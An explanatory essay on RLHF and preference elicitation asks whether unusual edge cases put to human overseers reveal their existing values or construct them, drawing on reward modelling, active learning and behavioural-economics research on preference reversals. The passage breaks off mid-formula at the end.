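# Do edge cases reveal the values of the people who oversee AI, or construct them?

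## How AI training asks people about unusual cases

Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human judgements. People score a system's answers or pick the better of two, and the training moves the system towards the answers they preferred. Most of the cases are ordinary, such as a recipe, a summary or a question about history. Developers deliberately include some unusual ones because they expect them to show where a person draws a line that ordinary cases never come near. The person's verdict may reflect a view they already held, but it may also be partly a product of the question, the cases that came before it and how extreme those cases were. Either way, the system will apply that verdict to many other people's requests.

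An "overseer" is a person, or a model standing in for a person, whose judgements developers use to train or correct an AI system. The term covers those whom the technical literature calls by other names, including annotators, labellers and oracles.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's question. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model.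 The score only approximates what people want, so a language model optimised heavily for it can settle on repetitive or long-winded answers that score well but that people dislike (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Developers ask people to compare answers mainly because judging is easier than writing. Few people could write a good short poem about an optimistic goldfish, an example from Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, but most can say which of two such poems they like better. Developers also collect ratings of single answers (four out of five, say), but they mostly train on comparisons. They also choose the scale for those comparisons. An early version of Anthropic's chatbot Claude learned from an eight-point scale with no middle, so an overseer who found two answers equally good still had to produce a preference. Other scales have five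 points and allow a tie.

A reward model is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r, for each answer to a given request. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Liu and colleagues give a real example of this kind of data. A user asked two models who the president of South Africa was. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred the other answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. Suppose a reward model scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 0. By the formula, the chance that an overseer prefers the higher-scored answer is then 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. Scores of 12 and 10 would also give 88%, since only the difference counts, and equal scores give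 50%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

The formula allows for some inconsistency, so an overseer can pick the weaker answer one time in eight without contradicting it. Some versions also give each overseer a reliability parameter, β, which multiplies the difference in scores. With β at one half, the 88% above drops to 73%. But r depends only on the request and the answer, not on the case the overseer saw a minute earlier, the wording of the question, or the number of cases already judged that afternoon. If people approve of an answer after a shocking case and reject it after a mild one, the standard model can only average the two verdicts and treat the difference as noise. Lambert includes this among the things the problem specification leaves out, since preferences may shift while a person labels many examples in a row, but the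 method treats the labels as independent.

The wording of a question can change the preferences people state. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers changed only the question they asked participants, and the stated preferences moved towards each of three patterns the researchers had chosen in advance. The size of the effect varied with the task and the pattern. On the researchers' account, people hold underlying judgements of how good a behaviour is and can turn these into a stated preference in more than one way, and the question influences which way they use. If so, a change in someone's answer does not always mean a change in their values.

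### The assumption of a fixed objective

The formula rests on the assumption of a fixed true objective, meaning that each overseer has one set of values that questioning measures but does not alter. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out that the function the reward model learns is a surrogate for a "true reward function", and that researchers tacitly assume the same behaviour is best under both.

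In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) call the assumption that preferences are static unrealistic. In one of their examples, a woman named Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and some time later tells it to ignore that and order her a takeaway. A single static reward function can match only one of these preferences. Their alternative adds a label, θ, to the reward function for the person's state of mind. The same event can then score differently in different states, and the AI system's own actions can move the person from one state to another. They are mostly concerned with change over weeks or years of use. The worry about edge cases is narrower and in a way more awkward, because asking overseers for their judgments may itself change their values.

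In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind the usual practice: that each person has a preference about the answer in front of them, that the task captures it, and that combining many people's labels recovers the true signal. Researchers have debated the third at length because people disagree. The first two have had less attention, and they are hardest to defend in edge cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the assumptions probably hold where one answer is clearly better. For example, people don't need to work out their values to prefer an answer that names the correct president. The paper's doubts are about harmfulness, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters where an overseer may never have considered a similar case.

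Overseers' answers can also influence an AI system through written rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked over 1,000 people worldwide how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, which sets out the models' intended behaviour, and adopted changes where the two disagreed. Interpreting such a survey doesn't involve a formula that ignores the order of questions, but whoever runs it still has to decide what the answers are evidence of.

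### Letting an algorithm choose the question

Human judgements are expensive, so developers would like to spend them on cases that teach the reward model something. Active learning means letting an algorithm choose the next question according to how much it expects to learn from the answer. The algorithm starts with a pool of possible comparisons, estimates which one would most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, puts that one to an overseer, updates the model and chooses again. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models on the same labels and look for cases on which they disagree. (Some newer methods skip the pool and have a language model invent the case.)

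Such an algorithm tends to choose comparisons that the model predicts could go either way, and among those, pairs of answers that are very different from each other. In the simple linear version that Liu and colleagues work through, the information in one comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that A wins, multiplied by a term that grows with the difference between the features of the two answers. The first factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so for the same pair of features, an evenly matched comparison carries about 25 times as much information as one whose result the model can already predict.

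The evidence is mixed on how much it helps in practice to choose the questions people are asked rather than pick them at random. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, describe random choice of pairs as the popular approach. With few labels, they got better results from a method that arranges comparisons like the rounds of a Swiss chess tournament and picks the pairs expected to give the most information. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a similar method for language models, which chooses the next pair using a running estimate of response quality. The results in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) are less encouraging. Its main experiments use a simulated overseer, a program that always picks whichever of two behaviours has the higher total reward. With labels from real crowd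 workers, none of the methods the researchers tried did better with chosen questions than with random ones.

That failure may have happened simply because the labels came from a crowd, while the researchers had designed their method for a single overseer. But Kaufmann and colleagues observe that many studies in this field test new algorithms on simulated feedback. A simulated overseer has a fixed true objective because someone programmed it in. Savings measured that way therefore show that active learning works if overseers have a fixed objective, but not that people have one.

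### Four senses of "edge case"

An edge case can lie near the line between two verdicts. For example, a user says he has forgotten the password to his home router and asks a chatbot how to get in. The router may be his or his neighbour's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the examples in the Model Spec often use a hard request near an important decision boundary. In one example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan, while the rejected one makes help conditional on an ethical justification.

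Extreme cases lie at the far end of some scale, such as the number of people in danger. A request for help shutting down a hospital's computers is extreme but not a close call, since nearly everyone would refuse it. A developer learns little from an overseer's verdict on it. The request matters because it might change the overseer's view of the router question if that comes next.

A rare case is one that seldom comes up, such as a lone sailor, days from port, asking how to treat an infected wound with the veterinary antibiotics on board. OpenAI describes a "long tail" of such situations that appear only when very many people use a system, and acknowledges that no training process can cover them all. Overseers are unlikely to already have an opinion about a rare case, though it need not be dreadful or difficult.

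Finally, a case can set two principles against each other. A patient asks a chatbot for an honest estimate of how long she has to live and also asks it to keep her spirits up. The October version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write over 300,000 requests that force a choice between two legitimate values. In one, a user has 30 minutes before a board meeting and wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats. Zhang and colleagues also produced versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the two values, because the neutral wording did not push the models hard enough. They gave these requests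 to twelve language models and not to people, but OpenAI makes a similar observation about people in presenting its CoVal dataset. It says that overseers who judge value-sensitive answers are rarely just checking for correctness, and that they weigh things like caution against helpfulness.

The senses of "edge case" overlap, and active learning can find several kinds at once. Two very different answers may score equally because each has something the other lacks, so an algorithm that selects comparisons for their information can also find conflicts of principle. The algorithm also tends to pick rare cases, since the reward model has seen few like them. All of these are edge cases for the reward model, but not necessarily for the overseer, who may easily judge a case that the model is uncertain about and struggle with one that it scores confidently.

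### What revealing and constructing would mean

Suppose an overseer decides that the chatbot should help the man with the router, just after judging the case of the attack on the hospital. One question is whether she would have decided the same if the previous case had been a dull one about choosing a strong password. Another is whether she already had a rule, a habit of judgement or an inclination that settled the matter before anyone asked. A person can judge a case for the first time only once, so researchers approach the first question by giving different sequences of cases to different groups, or by returning to the same people later. They can only answer the second question indirectly.

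According to the revealing view, answers to edge cases report values that people already held. If so, any reasonable sequence of questions would have led to the same verdict, apart from random slips. According to the construction view, people form their answers when asked, based on whatever the question brings to mind, as a long line of psychological research suggests they often do. A different but equally reasonable sequence would then often have produced a different verdict, and there would be no earlier value by which to judge either verdict mistaken.

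On the reflection view, edge cases help people work out values that were real but unfinished. Someone who has never multiplied 17 by 24 has no stored answer, yet every sound method gives 408. If values are like that, a verdict can be new to the person who gives it without being an artefact of the questions. Early answers can vary on this view, as long as different reasonable sequences of questions eventually lead the person to similar answers.

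Agreement between sequences would not show that the answers measure what the developer meant to ask about. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an overseer who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Her answers may be consistent and report a real preference, but not the one the developer had in mind. The test also depends on which sequences count as "reasonable". Almost anyone's verdict will change under a sequence built to mislead, but such a sequence can distort a report of values the person already holds, so the change is not evidence that the values were constructed.

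## The view that edge cases reveal values people already hold

Two overseers can hold different values and still agree about every ordinary request a chatbot receives, because ordinary requests rarely bring out the difference. On the revealing view, a well-chosen edge case brings it out, even if an overseer's answer surprises her. She may never have thought about anything like the sailor's infected wound, and may need several minutes to decide. Her verdict still reflects values she already held if those values were enough to settle the case.

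### Why ordinary cases are not enough

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the point with the trolley problem, Philippa Foot's thought experiment. A train is heading for some people, and the conductor can divert it onto another track. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, would send it wherever it harms the fewest people. A deontologist, who judges actions by duties and prohibitions, would not turn it towards someone who was otherwise safe. Suppose that in every case so far, either one track was empty or the train was already on the track with fewer people. The consequentialist and the deontologist would agree every time, so both value systems would fit the verdicts equally well, however many a developer collected. To tell the two apart, the developer needs a case where the other track has fewer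 people but isn't empty, and such cases seldom come up unless someone invents them.

Some made-up numbers show how much one answer can do. Before asking anything, a developer gives each hypothesis about an overseer a probability of 0.5. When the other track is empty, an overseer of either kind approves of diverting the train with probability 0.95. Her answer was equally likely on both hypotheses, so the probabilities stay at 0.5, and a thousand more answers of this kind would leave them there. Now put five people ahead and one on the other track, and suppose that a consequentialist approves with probability 0.9 and a deontologist with probability 0.2. If she approves, Bayes' rule gives

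P(consequentialist, given approval) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If she disapproves, the probability falls to about 0.11. The developer can also calculate in advance how much information to expect from asking the question. Her verdict is uncertain by about 0.99 bits, of which about 0.60 would remain even if the developer knew which kind of overseer she was. The expected gain is the difference, about 0.40 bits. A full bit would establish which kind of overseer she is. A second approval on a similar case would raise the probability from 0.82 to about 0.95.

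On this argument, a case is useful when rival value systems predict different verdicts, and being unusual is not enough. If consequentialists and deontologists would each approve half the time, the overseer's answer is no evidence of which of them the overseer is, even if the case is agonising.

The calculation also treats 0.9 and 0.2 as facts about people's values that don't depend on which cases they judged earlier. Suppose a series of disaster cases had led deontologists to approve half the time. The probability that an overseer who approves is a consequentialist would then be only 0.64, but a developer who still assumed 0.2 would calculate 0.82.

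### Inventing the cases

Reddy and colleagues built an early method for inventing such cases, called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization). The algorithm first learns a simulator of its environment, which in their experiments was trained on records of random exploration. It uses the simulator to generate short imagined episodes and shows them to a user, who labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. It then trains several neural networks on the labels and uses their average prediction as the reward model. The cycle repeats until the user is satisfied, and an agent acts on the reward model only after that.

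Ideally, the algorithm would choose the question that most improved the eventual agent, but nobody can compute that for a realistic environment. ReQueST uses four substitutes. The first maximises uncertainty, measured by how far the networks' predictions diverge from their average, and tends to find cases near the line between two verdicts. (With the consequentialist and the deontologist in place of the networks, this measure gives the same 0.40 bits.) The second maximises predicted reward, to show the user what the model rates highly in case the model is wrong. The third minimises predicted reward, to collect examples of dangerous behaviour that ordinary data lack. Both the second and third produce extreme cases. The fourth maximises novelty, meaning distance from everything the user has already labelled, and so finds rare cases. None of the four directly selects for conflicts of principle.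 Maximising uncertainty would find the trolley case only if some networks had happened to learn the consequentialist's rule and others the deontologist's.

The search for high predicted reward provides one of the better practical arguments for asking about unusual cases. In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region on a flat map. Early on, the reward model had been trained on neutral positions near the start and good ones further up and to the right, so it predicted that positions past the goal would also be good. The algorithm therefore asked the user about the far corner, and the user's label of "neutral" corrected the mistake. If a developer never asks about unusual cases, the reward model will still score them.

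An algorithm that only chased information might produce episodes that no one could understand. ReQueST therefore chooses the episode τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is one of the four criteria, p(τ) is how probable the simulator considers the episode, and λ sets the size of the penalty for being unrealistic. With λ at zero, the algorithm is free to ask about impossible events. With λ very high, it asks about little that the user would not have met anyway. The best setting varied. In a car-racing game, where strange episodes were hard to interpret, Reddy and colleagues did best by keeping to episodes that the simulator considered possible. In the navigation task they switched the penalty off.

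During training in that task, the agent started in one corner of the map, far from a trap. In the test it started in the opposite corner, with the trap between it and the goal. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods used feedback only on behaviour that occurred in the training environment, so they did not learn about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But Reddy and colleagues had designed the test to require knowledge that ordinary experience would not supply. When they tested the agents from the usual starting point, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes did worse.

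All the users in these experiments were simulated. In the navigation task, the "user" was a program that checked whether a position lay inside the goal, inside the trap or outside both. Like other simulated overseers, it had a fixed objective that no question could change. Reddy and colleagues suggest that a real user could stop once the remaining uncertain cases look "genuinely ambiguous", rather than hard for the model but easy for a person. A program with a fixed rule never reaches that point. A human overseer might reach it quickly on moral questions, and if the algorithm kept asking, she would have to answer anyway.

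### Putting people in place of the program

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with human contractors. Their agent collected apples in a three-dimensional arena. In one version it could fall off the edge, and in another it had to avoid bumping into two red blocks that controlled its reward signal. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. One contractor then judged 500 simulated episodes of random movement. In a second round, one contractor judged 200 more, which the algorithm had built to score as high or as low as possible. Contractors judged each episode by drawing a curve that rated every moment from −1 to 1.

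In the version with the edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and its falls were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The standard agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to, but it eventually ate all three apples, while the ReQueST agent averaged two.

People can evidently understand invented episodes well enough to label them usefully, which the simulated experiments had left open. But the labels may not have reflected the contractors' own values, because Rahtz and colleagues told the contractors what to reward (getting closer to the nearest visible apple) and what to mark down (being close to the edge or a block). The researchers also searched for faulty curves and corrected them, which they could do because they knew what a correct curve looked like. Nobody has a comparable standard for the case of the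 man who wants to get into a router. All four comparison agents also included the second round, so the experiment does not show how much the specially built episodes contributed.

### Discovered preferences

Economists have a version of this view, with evidence from people. In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have coherent preferences but may not express them in their first choices in an unfamiliar task. Their choices come to reflect those preferences with practice, reflection and enough at stake. Anomalies such as preference reversals, in which someone chooses one bet but puts a higher price on another, would then be mistakes due to inexperience. *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* (Braga and Starmer, 2005) explores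 a similar interpretation, in which the anomalies are errors in stating preferences and do not contradict standard theory. If that is right, developers could correct for such errors fairly simply by discounting an overseer's first answers to edge cases and relying on the ones she gives after practice.

Even Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, the psychologists best known for documenting anomalies, once accepted something similar. They wrote in 1979 that people normally correct inconsistent preferences when they notice them, as *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) recounts. They gave no evidence for this, and Sugden suspects the concession was tactical.

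Some experiments do show the pattern Plott would expect. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online study in which participants had to try out fictitious goods to learn how much each was worth to them. They eventually learned most but not all of their preferences, and reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. But the experimenters had assigned the preferences, so the participants were certain to have preferences to discover. In that respect they resembled ReQueST's simulated user.

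Ferreira and Gravel acknowledge in *Revealing preference discovery* that the evidence is mixed when people bring their own preferences. They cite several experiments in which choices moved towards the standards of rational choice as people gained experience, including a 2001 study by Robin Cubitt, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden. Sugden cites the same study, along with later ones, as evidence that violations often persisted despite payment and repeated practice. Both descriptions can be true, since choices can become more consistent and still violate the standards. For an overseer's later answers to count as her real ones, though, they have to stop changing, and different experiences have to lead her to the same answers.

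Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested that second requirement with a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a sweet soft drink. Two hundred students, in 32 groups of five or seven, tasted it and then stated, in each of six rounds, how much money they would want for drinking another 60 ml. In every round the middle bid became the group's price, and those who had bid less drank the mixture and received that price. Students were assigned to groups at random, so Plott's hypothesis predicts that the groups' average bids should stay roughly equal as people discover how much they really mind the taste. A rival "shaping" hypothesis predicts that people adjust their bids towards the last price they saw. For instance, someone who asked for £1 when the price was 60p, and who moves halfway, asks for 80p next time. Each group's bids should then drift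 towards its own figure.

The groups did drift apart. In the first round, group membership explained 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce. By the sixth round it explained 57%, and bids within each group had moved closer together. Anyone who watched a single group would have seen bids settle down with practice, just as Plott describes, but the level at which they settled depended on the group. The same could be true of overseers. If a person's verdicts become steadier over a long session, she may have discovered her values or adapted to that session, and her steadiness alone does not show which. However, Tufano mentions another recent experiment that found no significant pull towards the market price. The result may also depend on the fact that hardly anyone has a settled view on what vinegar and Lucozade is worth, but people also lack settled views on many of the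 rare cases that developers put to overseers.

The conditions for discovery are also harder to meet when people judge AI systems. *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* describes a test in which participants repeatedly faced similar decisions about risk, received feedback on the consequences and had ample incentives to reflect. Overseers get plenty of repetition, but while people can learn what they want by losing a bet or drinking the vinegar, no event can show an overseer that her verdict on the router misstated her values. Developers also cannot easily pay her for reporting those values accurately, because they have no independent record of them.

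Kahneman's objection to Plott, which Sugden quotes, would apply even if the experiments had supported Plott better. Plott keeps the rational model wherever it works and uses psychology only to explain departures from it. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that studied illusions and took accurate sight for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue, and the same cue helps them judge distances on clear days. Similarly, whatever makes the previous case affect an overseer's judgment may also be part of how she judges ordinary cases. If so, developers cannot simply treat the influence of context as an error, remove it, and take what remains as her values.

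### Inherent preferences

The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson defended a looser version of the revealing view in 2008. He accepted that context affects choices but argued that researchers had exaggerated its importance by using unusual tasks, often designed to produce the effect. People find it hard to say how much something is worth in absolute terms, so they rely on whatever comparison the experimenter supplies. Simonson argued that they nonetheless have inherent preferences, which he defined as "stable preference components or dispositions" that a person has before any test. Some stay dormant until the person encounters the right object, and inherent preferences have the most influence when people actually experience the object. One of his examples was a pillow that attracted him at once. This view fits edge cases well because it allows a person to have a preference about something she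 has never encountered.

Simonson offered mainly a reinterpretation of other people's experiments. In *The Synthesis of Preference*, Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift add the useful argument that many context effects require stable preferences. A shopper choosing between two products may move towards one when the shop adds a third that is plainly inferior to it. This can happen only if she already recognises the third product as inferior. Similarly, a hospital attack can make the router request look mild only to someone who already thinks attacking hospitals is worse.

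But Kivetz and colleagues also concede that researchers cannot yet readily test whether an inherent preference produced a particular choice. Simonson may have had a dormant preference for the pillow, or the shop may have displayed it well. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), a reply from the construction side, calls inherent preferences an unclear notion and points out that stable preferences are compatible with construction. An overseer who works out her answer each time from the same considerations will keep giving the same answer. The reply also rejects using people's experience to identify inherent preferences, because context can influence how much they enjoy a thing as well as how much they expect to enjoy it.

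Kivetz and colleagues would rather combine the two positions, and they take up a formula that Tversky and Simonson had proposed in 1993. In slightly simplified notation, the value a person places on an option x within a set of options S is

V(x, S) = v(x) + w · g(x, S)

Here v is what the option is worth to her whatever the other options are, g is how much this particular set adds to or subtracts from that value, and w is the weight on g. If w is zero, her choices reveal v, apart from random slips. To separate v from g, a researcher has to show people the same option in different sets. Similarly, a developer who shows overseers each edge case in only one sequence cannot tell how much of a verdict is due to the case itself and how much to the cases around it.

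Kivetz and colleagues also suggest that the preferences people already hold are more general than a preference for a particular product. A buyer may always have wanted a faster computer but work out only in the shop whether that means a quicker processor or more cores. Likewise, an overseer may have cared about privacy for years but decide that this means turning away the man with the router only when someone asks her. The edge case would reveal her concern for privacy, but the reward model learns from her verdict, which could have gone the other way if the question had brought a different concern to mind.

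## The view that people construct their answers when asked

Supporters of the construction view think that when people answer an unfamiliar question, they usually work out what a general concern implies only once someone asks, as the overseer does when she judges the router.

Paul Slovic opens *The Construction of Preference* (1995) with a joke about three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had used to sort theories of value. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them. In the matching theory, a value is like a body temperature, which people read with some error. The second calls them as they are, which matches the theory that people know their values as directly as they know the multiplication table. The third says they "ain't nothing till I call them", which matches the theory that people construct their values when asked. Slovic thinks the evidence favours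 the third theory. The standard reward model fits the first, since it assumes a fixed score plus random error.

Fifteen years earlier, in an essay later reprinted as *Knowing What You Want* (2011), Slovic and his fellow psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein had described the assumption he was attacking. They called it "an article of faith" among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questions can bring these out without changing them.

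Constructing an answer is different from answering at random. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1992), in *Behavioral Decision Research*, reviewed how people simplify hard decisions, and Slovic adopts their picture of an "adaptive decision maker" who picks whichever of several methods suits the task. People may choose the option that is better on the most important attribute and ignore the rest, start from a prominent number and adjust it, or look for an extra consideration that makes one option clearly better. An overseer's method can depend on how much time she has, how complicated the case is, and whether she has to choose, rate or name a price.

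Slovic also quotes the mathematical psychologist David Krantz, who went further and suggested that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized", because people have many goals and no fixed rate for trading one against another. If so, the score r that a reward model learns would not correspond to anything in the overseer.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the theory to AI. If people construct their preferences partly through using a system, a developer who measures only whether those preferences are satisfied cannot tell a system that respects people's choices from one that has influenced what they want.

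### From basic values to a particular answer

In 1991 Fischhoff described the disagreement as a scale. At one end, people have articulated values, meaning a ready answer to any question about what they want, so a researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other end, they have only basic values, such as caring about privacy, and must derive each answer from them. In between, people have settled views on some questions and derive the rest. The same overseer can therefore be near the first end when she judges a rude answer and near the second when she judges the router request.

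People need more than basic values to derive an answer. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) observe that people look for cues in a world that may be "indifferent, helpful, or manipulative". They add that people who understand what influences their inferences have a better chance of learning what they want. This position is milder than Krantz's because it allows a person to be wrong about her own values.

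Whether people already have an answer or construct one when asked depends largely on their experience. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, rank goods by how often people buy them. Groceries come first, followed by appliances, cars and homes. Clean air and wilderness come last. People may care a great deal about them but have never had to express that in money.

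Gregory and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment that shows what can happen at that end. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people how serious a loss to society one death was from each of 34 causes, compared with a standard loss. One group's standard was $1,000,000 and another's was $10,000. The multipliers should have differed by a factor of 100, but they were nearly the same. On average, people put a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the larger standard and 0.89 times the smaller one, which makes it either $910,000 or $8,900. Across the 34 causes, the two groups' average multipliers had a correlation of 0.94. People evidently had a stable sense of which deaths were worse and no dollar figure to go with it. (Economists later named a similar pattern coherent arbitrariness.)

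Overseers might be in the same position. They could agree, no matter how they were asked, that attacking a hospital's computers is worse than getting into a router, and still have no fixed idea of how bad a request must be before a chatbot should refuse. Asking them to compare requests helps with the ranking, but a chatbot has to help or refuse, and the ranking does not settle where refusals should start.

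The theory predicts that an overseer will construct much of her answer in rare cases, where she has no stored verdict, and in conflicts of principle, which require a trade-off she may never have made. When a case is near the line between two verdicts, a small change in the weight she gives one consideration is enough to change her answer. Gregory and colleagues add that the more complex a problem is, the more likely people are to use only part of the information, typically without realising it. The theory predicts much less construction in extreme cases, such as the hospital attack.

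### Two bets in Las Vegas

The best-known evidence for construction comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic ran one of their experiments, published in 1973, on the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. In a typical pair of bets, as Slovic describes it, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each chip was worth 25 cents, and both bets paid nine chips on average.

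Players first chose between the bets and later stated the lowest price they would accept for each. About half chose the safe bet, but about 88% put a higher price on the long shot. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

Suppose one of these players asks 8 chips for the safe bet and 12 for the long shot. If her prices reflect what the bets are worth to her, she would be equally happy with the long shot or 12 chips, and with the safe bet or 8 chips. She would rather have 12 chips than 8, so she should prefer the long shot, but she chose the safe bet. An experimenter could sell her the long shot for 12 chips, let her exchange it for the safe bet, and buy that back for 8. She would have lost 4 chips without playing either bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed that people who stuck to such answers would keep losing money each time these trades were repeated.

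Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking give the same ranking. Weight meets this requirement because a stone that is heavier than another on a pan balance is also heavier on a scale with a sliding weight. Slovic points out that choosing and pricing look like two equivalent ways to measure which bet a person prefers, but they give different answers, which violates procedure invariance.

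Economists did not like this. Charles Plott, who later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, and David Grether ran experiments in 1979 intended "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen objections and possible flaws. They offered real incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks and for attempts to bargain. Another concern on the list was that psychologists had run the earlier sessions, which might have made participants behave oddly, so economists ran the new ones. The reversals persisted. In 1982 the economist Robert Reilly placed the money on the desk in front of participants and raised the possible losses. He found somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number.

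Two later studies did get rid of the reversals, using market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Players could avoid the penalties by changing either their prices or their choices until the two matched, so their consistency doesn't show that practice had uncovered what they wanted, as a defender of the revealing view could argue.

In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out where the inconsistency arose by adding a third option, a sum of money between the prices a person had given the two bets. The player above would also choose between 10 chips and each bet. If she takes the 10 chips over the long shot, which she had priced at 12, her price was too high by the standard of her own choices. Circular preferences accounted for 10% of the reversals. The other 90% violated procedure invariance, mostly because people priced the long shot higher than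 their choices implied. The researchers suggest that someone who has to answer in money focuses more on amounts of money. When they replaced cash prizes with things like a week's cinema pass or dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Slovic adds that "overpricing" is only a label, and doesn't imply that the choice shows the true preference or that the price is a mistake.

The same thing happens when people choose between things they care about for moral or political reasons. In one experiment that Slovic reports, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher money value on the computer. In another, 67% chose the more expensive of two road-safety programmes, which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who found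 the expensive programme equally attractive at $40 million would presumably reject it at its actual price of $55 million. Inferred this way from people's answers, only 4% would have chosen the expensive programme. People put lives first when choosing, but filling in a number made them think about the trade-off between money and lives. A developer who asks overseers to choose between a cautious answer and a helpful one may likewise get a different balance from one who asks how much caution they would give up for a certain amount of help.

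### Reversals in moral judgement

*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) tested whether moral verdicts are firmer than prices for odd bets. Its six studies, with 719 participants in total, used dilemmas in which a person kills one to save others. One action killed directly, as pushing someone to his death would, and saved many. The other killed indirectly, through an intervening mechanism, as pulling a lever would, and saved only a few.

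Landy and colleagues found that people rated direct killing as worse than the other action when they judged the two separately, even though direct killing saved more lives. When people judged the two together, they rated direct killing as less bad. The reversal appeared both when the researchers compared different groups of people and when the same people did both tasks.

A plausible explanation is that the number of people saved is hard to assess alone. Someone who reads that an action saves many people may not know whether that is a lot for this kind of dilemma, but she can easily tell that many is more than a few. She can judge the violence of a direct killing without a comparison. If this explanation is right, defenders of the revealing view can reply that judging the actions together gives people information they lacked, and so better measures the values they already held.

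That reply works less well for the other two reversals. Participants judged the direct killing to be the better action more often when they had to find the point at which two actions were equally good (a matching task) than when they chose between the actions or rated them. It is harder to argue that one of these tasks left out a fact that another included. People who said they trusted their intuitions were also more prone to the reversals. This is some evidence that how a person reasons at the time matters, though the correlation could have other explanations. Landy and colleagues conclude only that people construct moral judgements "at least sometimes".

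If overseers' verdicts on conflicts of principle depend on whether they rate answers one at a time or compare them, a reward model trained on the ratings could score one answer higher while a reward model trained on the comparisons scores the other higher, even though both learned correctly from the same people.

### Query theory

Reversals show that answers vary with the question, but they show little about how people arrive at them. In 2007 Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed a mechanism, called query theory, to explain the endowment effect, in which people ask more money for an object they own than they would pay to acquire it. Query theory attributes the difference to the order of a person's thoughts, whereas the usual explanation is that owners dislike losing things.

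According to the theory, someone who has to name a price breaks the task into smaller questions, or queries, such as "why would I want this?" and "why would I do without it?" She answers them one at a time. She gives more and fuller answers to the first query, partly because her attention is limited and partly because thinking of reasons on one side makes it harder to recall reasons on the other. She bases the price on the reasons she has come up with. Sellers start with the reasons for having the object and buyers start with the reasons for not having it, so they can name different prices even when they know the same facts.

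The researchers tested this by asking people to list their thoughts as they decided. They scored each list as

2 × (median position of unfavourable thoughts − median position of favourable thoughts) / number of thoughts

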